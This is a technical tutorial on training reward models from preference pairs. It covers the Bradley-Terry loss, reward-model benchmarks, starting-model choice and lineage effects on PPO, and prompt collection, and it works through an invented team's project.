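# How to build a reward model from an instruction-tuned language model and preference data

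## What a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of writing text. A higher number stands for an answer that people would judge better. Developers train the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They then use the scores to train another language model or to pick among its answers. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a tactful reply. Judging an answer is also far easier than writing one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, so comparisons rely on a skill that most annotators have.

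In an invented example, a team wants to improve an assistant that answers general questions and has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model). The team collects 10,000 comparisons. Three people separately label 2,000 of these, and one person labels each of the remaining 8,000.

### From continuing text to answering requests

Every model in such a project starts with pretraining, in which developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The pretrained model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Lambert compares how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which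 had further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

Instruction tuning is the first part of that further training. Developers train the model on example conversations in a fixed chat format, where special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They usually count prediction errors only on the assistant's tokens. Developers usually start from the resulting instruction-tuned model when they build a reward model.

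Most later projects adapted the sequence OpenAI used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI first tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of the model's answers, and then trained the tuned model to score highly on the reward model. Annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to the paper, the annotators' labels represented the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers who instructed them, and the invented team's reward model will have the same limit.

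### Two uses for the score

The policy is the model the team wants to improve. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This loop runs over thousands of batches or more, often with a penalty that grows as the policy moves further from its initial version.

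Best-of-N is simpler. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the system keeps the top one. No weights change. The price is computation, since at N = 16 the team generates sixteen answers to deliver one. (Developers can also go on to train the policy on the winning answers, which goes by the name of rejection sampling.)

A reward model can work well for best-of-N and still fail in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N only chooses among answers that the original policy writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually change the policy until it writes answers it would almost never have written at the start.

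### Replacing the last layer

A language model passes each input token through a stack of layers, which turn it into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, called the hidden state. The last layer of an ordinary model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that produces a single number by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. The new layer starts from scratch, but the layers beneath it start with the weights of the original model, so the choice of that model matters a lot.

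The reward model computes a single score from the hidden state at the last token of the conversation, normally the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Language models of this kind compute each hidden state only from the tokens up to that point, so only the last hidden state draws on the whole prompt and answer.

The chat format of the preference pairs has to match the starting model, because model families use different markers. Lambert warns in *Lecture 2* of his course that a small mismatch between the format and the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, can break training. If the team formats its pairs for one family and trains a model from another, the score comes from a position that had no special role in the starting model's earlier training.

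During training, the reward model scores the two answers in a pair separately, unlike the annotator, who saw them side by side. Each input is the prompt joined to one answer, and the model uses the same weights for both. The two scores are compared only in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

### The probability and the loss

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for turning comparisons into ratings. It assigns every item a positive strength *p* and sets the probability of preferring A to B at *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). A neural network's output can be any number, negative ones included, so reward modelling writes each strength as *e* raised to the reward *r*. Dividing top and bottom by *e* to the *r*(A) gives

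P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. It gives 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The loss for one pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the invented team's reward model, partway through training, gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Training adjusts the weights to widen the gap, and the adjustment is scaled by one minus the probability, here 0.31. If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the same scores would give a gap of −0.8 and a loss of 1.17. The adjustment would be in the opposite direction and scaled by 0.69, more than twice as much as with the correct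 label.

| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the label | Loss | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change its weights. The largest updates come from pairs where its scores contradict the label, which include mistakes by both the reward model and the annotators.

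Suppose 100 people compare these two answers and 69 prefer the first. At a reward gap of 0.8, each of those 69 labels pulls the gap wider with strength 0.31, and each of the other 31 pulls it narrower with strength 0.69. Both totals are about 21, so the gap stays at 0.8. The gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one answer, and doesn't directly measure how much better that answer is. A trivial improvement produces a wide gap if everyone notices it, while an important one produces no gap if half the annotators miss it and choose the other answer. Wrong labels shrink gaps in the same way as honest disagreement.

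### Why scores from different prompts do not compare

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a negative reward does not mean a bad answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore shifts each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average is zero before comparing the models.

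Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores also leaves the loss unchanged. For example, all answers to a question about capital cities could score 4 points higher, and all answers to a question about tax 2 points lower. In practice, one set of weights produces all the scores, so scores for different prompts may be roughly comparable, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

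Best-of-N avoids this problem because it ranks answers to a single prompt. The problem arises when a team filters training data with a rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 2", which compares scores across prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the best answer per prompt keeps all five prompts, while taking the five highest scores overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. He notes that the second method can bias the selection toward easy prompts. The invented team should therefore rank answers within each prompt instead of using an absolute threshold.

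### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and it overrates some answers. Selecting or training for high scores favours those answers. Over-optimisation is the point at which the policy's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or declines. Gao and colleagues made the classic early measurement of this with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller models' scores using reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better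 than chance.

That threshold comes from old models and synthetic labels, so the invented team should not plan around it. More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score it could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper used 300 comparisons for each prompt, which no human labelling project would copy, and it has not tested the curve with human preferences or with a policy in training. Still, the slow growth is a reason to spend the next month's budget on better pairs before buying ten times as many.

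### How a benchmark scores a reward model

Training a policy is a slow way to find out whether a reward model is good, so researchers built benchmarks that need only the model's scores. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used one. Each item is a prompt with one better and one worse answer. The reward model scores each answer separately, and its accuracy is the share of items where the better answer scores higher. Guessing gets 50%. Many items have a checkable reason for the ranking, such as working code paired with the same code containing a bug. Older test sets instead recorded the opinions of annotators, who disagreed so often that accuracy on those sets topped out between 60 and 70%.

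*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unreleased questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the right answer must outscore all the others, so guessing gets 25%. This format alone lowers scores, because a reward model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The prompts are also more difficult. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong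 answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model works for best-of-N sampling quite well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the answers selected from sixteen candidates. The link to reinforcement learning results was weak. Low scores identified poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similar policies, and some high scorers did badly when their starting model came from a different lineage than the policy. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", which seems about right. Accuracy counts an item won by 0.01 the same as an item won by 3, yet the two gaps affect a policy in training very differently.

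### The order of the work

A project starts with choosing a model, followed by collecting prompts and answers, writing guidelines, labelling, checking the labels, and doing a first training run. The steps come in this order because later steps can't reliably fix problems left by earlier ones. New prompts will not reliably supply an ability that the starting model lacks. Even good guidelines cannot produce judgements about a kind of question that is missing from the set. Careful annotators who follow a vague guideline will apply their own ideas of "better", and may still agree with one another. A check for disagreement needs more than one label per pair, and only 2,000 of the invented team's 10,000 pairs will have that. Training then treats every label that passes the checks as correct.

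The steps can be done in order on a small batch first, rather than once each at full size. Taking a few hundred pairs through every step, including training, will expose most faults in the guideline before the other nine thousand or so are labelled. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth around half a million dollars, as a series of batches. In his account, the goals and methods narrow early on, and the buyer throws away much of the first deliveries.

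## Choosing the starting model for the intended use

A team should decide how it will use the reward model's scores before comparing starting models, because a starting model that works very well for best-of-N sampling can do badly in reinforcement learning. It should also check whether an existing reward model meets its needs, since many are openly available and using one requires no new labels.

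### The case for reusing a reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages without collecting new human labels. The last stage was reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The group used the reward model as released. The policy answered 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older public set of conversations, and a penalty lowered the reward for overlong answers.

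They measured the effect on Arena-Hard v2, where a prompted language model (an LLM judge) compares the policy's answers to open-ended prompts with those of a fixed reference model. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. On creative writing, the finished model still had a lower win rate than the official GLM-4.5-Air release, which reached 60.3%.

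Reusing an existing reward model meant the group didn't have to label data, but they still had to run experiments. When they trained on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts, the policy got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. They also tried HelpSteer3, a public dataset with more varied and complex requests. The reward rose slowly on those prompts, while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. They concluded that this reward model could not reliably judge answers to requests with complicated constraints.

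The reward model's benchmark results fit that conclusion. In the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues report, it scored 96.4 on staying on topic and 94.0 on safety, but only 50.0 on precise instruction following. A team considering reusing a reward model can check its scores in each domain and avoid using it for the kinds of prompts on which it scores poorly.

The invented team should therefore try released reward models first, since they are free. Its annotators can label a few hundred pairs, and the team can then score those pairs with two or three of the models. If one model agrees with the annotators about as often as they agree with each other, collecting 10,000 new comparisons would add little, at least for best-of-N. If even the best model agrees with them much less often, the team should read the pairs where that model and the annotators disagree. If the team wants shorter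 answers than the model's original labellers liked, for example, many of those pairs will show it.

### The case against, when the scores drive reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence against using a released reward model off the shelf comes from an experiment by Malik and colleagues. They trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B after its supervised stage, separately against each of 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks, most of which have checkable answers. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. A version of Tülu 3 trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

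| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tülu 3 8B, prompts matching the PPO prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| 2 built on Tülu 3 8B, prompts from a different collection | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| 3 built on Tülu 3 8B, low scorers used as a control | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |

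The nine reward models in the first row span almost 19 points on the benchmark, yet their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another. The three built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers in best-of-N, but one of them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop in policy performance to lineage, the chain of training runs a model descends from. They repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and the gap remained.

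Comparing three of the reward models isolates the effect of the starting model well. One was based on Llama and two on Tülu, and all three were trained on the same preference pairs with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama-based reward model scored about 10 points higher on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it scored 3 to 4 points lower.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B were both trained from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so even the "different lineage" in this experiment is fairly closely related. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, so the experiment does not show how a less closely related starting model would perform. They also compared only three reward models and did not run the reverse test, with Llama Instruct as the policy. It therefore remains possible that reward models built on Llama Instruct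 are poor at guiding PPO whatever the policy.

Rufus-Air used a reward model from the Qwen family and a policy from the GLM family, which seems to contradict the lineage result but does not refute it.

The two projects measured different things. Rufus-Air improved a lot on Arena-Hard v2, which tests open-ended chat, but its scores hardly changed on tasks with checkable answers, the kind that made up most of Malik and colleagues' average. Chang and colleagues also did not train a second version against a reward model built on GLM, so nobody knows how much the mismatch hurt Rufus-Air's results.

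Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than the model itself. A team can download the public preference pairs used to train that model and train on them again, starting from a model related to its own policy. This takes some computing time but no new labelling. For a reinforcement learning project, the resulting model is a better baseline than the released one, and a reward model trained on the team's new comparisons should have to beat it.

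The two reward models in the second row of the table also had the right lineage, but their training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts, and the policies trained with them scored 1 to 3.7 points below those in the first row. The prompts in the preference pairs should therefore resemble the prompts the policy will train on.

### How much the model family matters

In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard started from Meta's Llama 3 models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether this was a good default. They trained 40 chat models, with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters, on the same small public set of human comparisons. For each model, they tried ten learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. They saved a copy every 20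 updates, kept the copy that did best on a separate set of comparisons, and scored it on the original version of RewardBench.

Ahrabian and colleagues report gains of up to 14% over the Llama model in the same size group. That figure matches the gap of 14 percentage points among the smallest models, where Gemma 2 2B scored 69.9 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6, but the Gemma model has about twice as many parameters. Among models of roughly the invented team's size, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 76.1 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.7, a gap of 7.4 points. They also trained every model on ratings instead of comparisons. With ratings, the best model of this size was Gemma 2 9B, which led Llama 3.1 8B by about 5 points.

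Scores within a size group varied by more than the gap between the default and the highest-scoring model. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 scored 54.5, close to guessing. Some of that variation probably comes from the training method, because Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability when training with the Bradley-Terry loss than when training on ratings. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, scored 60.9 when they trained it on comparisons and 84.3 when they trained it on ratings of the same answers. A low score after one small training run is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsuitable.

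A team that picks a starting model from ordinary benchmark results, without training each candidate as a reward model, shouldn't rely on high correlations alone. Ahrabian and colleagues checked about 30 common benchmarks, and many had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the reward-modelling score. But the models ranged from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, which alone produces high correlations. A team choosing among good models needs to know which few are best, so the researchers also counted how many of a benchmark's top five models were among the top five reward models. A benchmark needed only two of the top five and seven of the top ten to stay in the main comparison.

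A formula that combined four benchmarks with the parameter count raised the overlap by 18% on average for lists of five to ten models. Two of the benchmarks test coding, one tests the handling of toxic language, and one tests instruction following. The final formula was fitted to the same 40 models it then ranked, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Published benchmarks can narrow a long list of models to a short one, but they can't identify the best model on it.

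None of the models in these comparisons is newer than 2024, so the family rankings are already dated. On RewardBench 2, a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 8B scored 78.4, while one from the same series built on the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1. This isn't a controlled test of the two starting models, but it is a reason not to assume that the latest release makes the best reward model.

### Which training stage to start from

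Developers often release several versions of a model from different stages of training. Tülu 3 8B is useful for comparing them because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage. The model first went through supervised instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Two studies built reward models from all three checkpoints, the Llama 3.1 8B base model they were trained from, and Meta's Instruct version of that base model.

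| Starting model | Ahrabian and colleagues, trained on ratings | Ahrabian and colleagues, trained on comparisons | Malik and colleagues, trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 72.9 | not reported | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised stage | 84.2 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 80.2 | 58.8 | 68.7 |

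The first two columns are scores on RewardBench and the third is on the harder RewardBench 2, so scores are comparable only within a column. In both studies, every tuned version scored higher than the untuned model wherever the two could be compared. Malik and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 68.2 untuned and 73.3 in its Instruct version. Starting from an instruction-tuned model is the best-supported advice in this section.

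The best tuned version seems to depend on how the reward model is trained. In the first column, which Ahrabian and colleagues highlight, the reward models learned to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The supervised Tülu checkpoint leads there, and the later alignment stages lower performance by 3 to 5%. When the same group trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, as the invented team will, Llama Instruct did much better than every Tülu checkpoint. Malik and colleagues also rank it first among the descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned their training settings mostly on the supervised Tülu checkpoint, which should have favoured Tülu if anything.

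The studies disagree mainly about the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues lost about 3 points by starting after DPO instead of before it, whichever way they trained. Malik and colleagues found that the three Tülu checkpoints scored within half a point of one another, although the safety score fell from 89.8 to about 86 after the supervised stage while most other domains improved. They trained their reward models on roughly 350,000 pairs, far more than the other study used, and the extra data may have hidden differences between the starting models. The change of benchmark could also explain the disagreement. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these explanations, and the evidence on individual stages comes almost entirely from Tülu 3. Llama Instruct's lead is also evidence against a general rule that preference training harms a starting model, because Meta trained it on preferences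 too.

For reinforcement learning, the starting checkpoint's exact training stage seems to matter less than which model it descends from. In the PPO experiment, reward models built on the supervised Tülu checkpoint and on the final one produced almost equally good policies. The hypothetical team can start from any instruction-tuned checkpoint of its own assistant that it has available.

### What carries over from the starting model

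Reward models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual domains. In tests by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same combined training data had nearly equal averages of 73.3 and 72.8. In mathematics, however, the Qwen version scored 71.6 and the Llama version 61.7. A reward model built on the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9 in mathematics, also below the Qwen version. In safety, the Llama version scored higher than the Qwen version, at 89.6 compared with 79.8.

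Malik and colleagues connect the mathematics result to the Qwen models' strength in the subject. The advantage also depends on the training data. When both models learned only from the Tülu pairs, Qwen scored 64.5 in mathematics and Llama 63.9. A starting model's strength seems to help only if the preference pairs train the reward model to use it.

A weakness in the starting model can do more damage than you would expect from its average score. If the model cannot tell a correct derivation from a faulty one, training can still lower the loss by rewarding other differences between chosen and rejected answers, such as tidy formatting or length. Best-of-N then picks the tidiest derivation, and reinforcement learning teaches the policy to write tidy ones. The invented team's assistant answers general questions, so before shortlisting a model, the team should list the kinds of question that matter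 most and check the model's ability on each.

Reward models also give slightly higher scores to text written by their own starting model. Malik and colleagues scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that each family of reward models ranked answers from models in the same family higher than other reward models did. This bias hardly affects best-of-N, where one policy writes all the candidates, but it matters if the team uses the scores to compare policies from different families or to filter a dataset that several models wrote.

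A reward model also inherits values from its starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score a large vocabulary of one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and of their pretrained versions.

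To rule out the training data as the cause, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then levelled off. It shrank as they used more pairs, and they estimate that it took about 100,000 or more to remove it. In an exploratory test with Qwen, the gap remained even after 100,000 pairs.

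The smallest set in that experiment had 13,000 pairs, so the invented team's 10,000 would probably leave most of such a gap in place. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The test used one-word answers and focused on two groups of values, and the reward models the researchers trained themselves had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. They also trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them, and this may preserve more of the starting model than full training would. A sensible precaution is to include some advice and opinion questions in the pilot and check which answers each candidate scores highest.

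### Size, tokenizer, licence and running cost

Larger starting models generally make better reward models, but the gains can be modest. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores on the first RewardBench rose with size across Qwen2.5 Instruct models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In tests by Malik and colleagues, however, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tülu. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found only marginal gains from scaling up to 70 billion parameters for reward models that output a single number. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, though, these models did better than reward models that write out a judgement.

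A smaller reward model with better data and training can outperform a larger one. The Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, above every 70-billion-parameter model in the published table. A team with a fixed budget should probably use a starting model about the size of the policy and spend what it saves on preference pairs.

The cost of running a large reward model depends on its intended use. The team pays for scoring only during training if it uses the model for reinforcement learning, but on every request the service handles if it uses the model for best-of-N. At N = 16, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scores sixteen answers per request and does almost nine times as much arithmetic per token as the invented team's 8-billion-parameter policy. It also needs more memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes,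 while a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than many single accelerators hold.

Reinforcement learning is harder to set up when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers, and Malik and colleagues avoided the combination for this reason. The training system has to turn the policy's tokens back into text, wrap it in the reward model's chat format and tokenize it again. A mistake such as a missing end marker raises no error but produces worse scores. In best-of-N sampling, the same conversion happens once per finished answer and is easier to check.

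Licences can vary even within a model family. Malik and colleagues list Qwen2.5 7B Instruct under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the 72-billion-parameter version under Qwen's own licence. Tülu 3 comes under the Llama 3.1 licence because it descends from Llama. Teams that train on public preference pairs should check the data as well, since answers or labels from a commercial model come under the supplier's terms. Ruling out a model on these grounds before the pilot avoids wasted work.

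### Running the pilot comparison

The published results narrow the field, but they come from other people's prompts and mostly from older models. A small training comparison gives the team its own evidence:

1. Shortlist three or four instruction-tuned models that pass the checks on licence and cost. For reinforcement learning, include a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage.
2. Choose one set of pilot pairs and split it by prompt into a training part, a small part for tuning and a held-out part. No prompt should appear in more than one of them.
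3. Put the pairs into each model's own chat format.
4. Train each model at several learning rates and use the tuning part to pick its best run.
5. Score the same held-out pairs with each model's best run, and record which pairs each one gets right as well as the totals.

Searching learning rates separately for each starting model matters because a single shared rate could easily favour whichever model it happens to suit. With one starting model, one set of pairs and one pass through the data, Malik and colleagues got average scores of 57.2, 60.0 and 55.6 at three learning rates. That 4.4-point spread is about as large as the differences between starting models that the pilot is meant to detect. Ahrabian and colleagues searched between 0.0000005 and 0.000005 for their comparison-trained models, which is a reasonable starting range.

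The hypothetical team has not collected its own comparisons yet, so it runs the pilot on public pairs whose prompts resemble its own. It holds out 2,000 of them. Candidate A is the instruction-tuned checkpoint of the team's own assistant, and candidate B is a model of similar size from another family. A orders 1,450 of the held-out pairs correctly (72.5%), and B orders 1,480 correctly (74.0%).

To judge whether a lead of 1.5 points could be luck, the team should look only at the pairs where one candidate is right and the other is wrong. The two disagree on 240 pairs, and B is right on 135 of them and A on 105. The other 1,760 pairs, which both get right or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. If the candidates were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would typically be about √240, or 15.5. The observed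 difference is 30, so

z = (135 − 105) / √240 = 1.94

The conventional threshold is 1.96, which two equally good candidates would exceed about 5% of the time. This result is borderline, and the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a 3-point lead for B. If the team had tested them on separate sets of 2,000 pairs, the same accuracies would have given a z of only about 1.1, which is why both should score the same pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of this size, the team would need about 4,200 held-out pairs.

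The calculation accounts only for chance in which pairs were held out. Training adds its own randomness. In Malik and colleagues' results, reward models with identical listed settings differed by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the benchmark, which is a large part of B's lead. Comparing more candidates also makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. With four equally good models, the largest gap between any two will look at least this convincing about one time in five. The team should train A and B again with a different random seed before treating the lead as real.

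If B's 1.5-point lead in accuracy holds up, B is the better choice for best-of-N, provided it does no worse on the questions that matter most and costs no more to run. For reinforcement learning, the team should choose A, because B's lead is small compared with the 3 to 4 points that policies lost in the closest comparison of lineages. Among reward models of the right lineage, far larger differences in accuracy made almost no difference to the policy.

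The team can still change the starting model later. Preference pairs are plain text and can train any starting model, so the team can repeat the comparison with little extra work once it has its own labels. Until then, it should store the pairs without any model-specific chat markers.

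## Gathering varied prompts and answers to compare

During training, a reward model learns only from the comparisons in its dataset. For any other kind of prompt or answer, its scores depend on what the starting model already knew and how well the training generalizes. A dataset can be too narrow in its prompts, in its answers, or in how the two answers in a pair differ. If no prompt asks for help editing a text, the reward model gets no direct training on what makes a good edit. If one model wrote all the answers in one style, the scores become less reliable when a policy in training drifts into another style. If the chosen answer is nearly always the longer one, the reward model can fit nearly all the labels by favoring longer answers.

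### Starting from real requests

The best starting point is a random sample of requests people have sent to the assistant, because it has the same mix of tasks as the traffic the policy will serve. The PPO results also support this choice, since policies did worse when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts.

A team without users can sample from public logs such as WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that people agreed to share. Malik and colleagues drew on WildChat for RewardBench 2, and their procedure would suit training prompts too. They used one classifier to rate quality and another to identify the topic, and inspected the results by hand. This left about 3,000 prompts, and further manual checks removed more than a third of them.

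The team should record a few properties of every prompt to see what the sample lacks. The errors in this table are predictions based on how training works, not measured results.

| Property | Example of a narrow set | What the reward model may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Almost all factual questions | Gives a low score to an inventive answer to a creative request |
| Difficulty | Only questions the policy finds easy | Cannot tell a sound argument from a plausible one |
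| Language | Only English | Rewards an English answer to a question in Hindi |
| Length | Only one-line prompts | Overlooks that an answer ignored half of a long document |
| Number of turns | Only opening messages | Overlooks that an answer contradicts an earlier turn |

Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that annotators normally compare only the answers to the last message in a conversation. If they compare answers at every turn, the conversation continues from the chosen answer, and each turn becomes a separate training prompt. A six-turn conversation then yields six pairs on one subject, so the number of conversations is a better measure of variety than the number of pairs. All six pairs should also stay together when the data is split into training and test sets.

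Real prompts are often vague, which affects the answers. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sorted 1,500 prompts by quality, sampled several answers to each from Llama 3 8B, and scored the answers with an existing reward model. Both the best and the worst answers scored higher when the prompt was clearer. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite prompts that led to a low-scoring answer. Training Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs from the rewritten prompts raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 11.9% to 18.8%. Removing weak prompts instead of rewriting them lowered it to 9.0%.

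That experiment trained policies directly on labels from an existing reward model and did not train a new one. Human reviewers found that only 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task. A reward model for a public assistant must also judge answers to vague questions, including answers that ask what the user meant. The invented team should therefore repair prompts that nobody could answer, such as one that refers to a missing attachment, but leave many of the merely vague ones alone.

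### Filling the gaps

A random sample represents common requests well but includes few rare ones, and a much larger pool can be just as unbalanced. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered SynPref-40M, 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and used language models to sort the prompts by task.

| Task | Share of SynPref-40M | Expected number in a random 10,000 |
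|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 40.4% | 4,040 |
| Coding and debugging | 32.7% | 3,270 |
| Advice seeking | 10.9% | 1,090 |
| Mathematics | 7.5% | 750 |
| Creative writing | 4.1% | 410 |
| Editing | 0.41% | 41 |
| Role play | 0.37% | 37 |
| Brainstorming | 0.16% | 16 |

Two tasks make up 73% of the pool. More than 95% of the pairs are in English, and language models wrote some or all of the text in over 99% of them. The full pool has roughly 148,000 role-play pairs, but a random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain only about 37. Reward models trained on a curated part of this pool led seven benchmarks, so the imbalance did not prevent high average scores. However, RewardBench 2 has no role-play domain, so a weakness in role-play would hardly show in its results.

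Even millions of human votes can leave gaps in coverage. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image generation on about 5 million votes between pairs of images. They report that preference votes capture general appeal but leave a reward model largely unable to detect properties the votes rarely reflect, such as whether every requested object appears.

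Rare categories also make a reward model hard to test. Suppose that in 2% of the invented team's 10,000 pairs, at least one answer refuses the request. That is 200 pairs, and a 10% test split holds 20 of them. If the reward model orders 14 of the 20 correctly, its accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102

or about 10 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about one time in 17.

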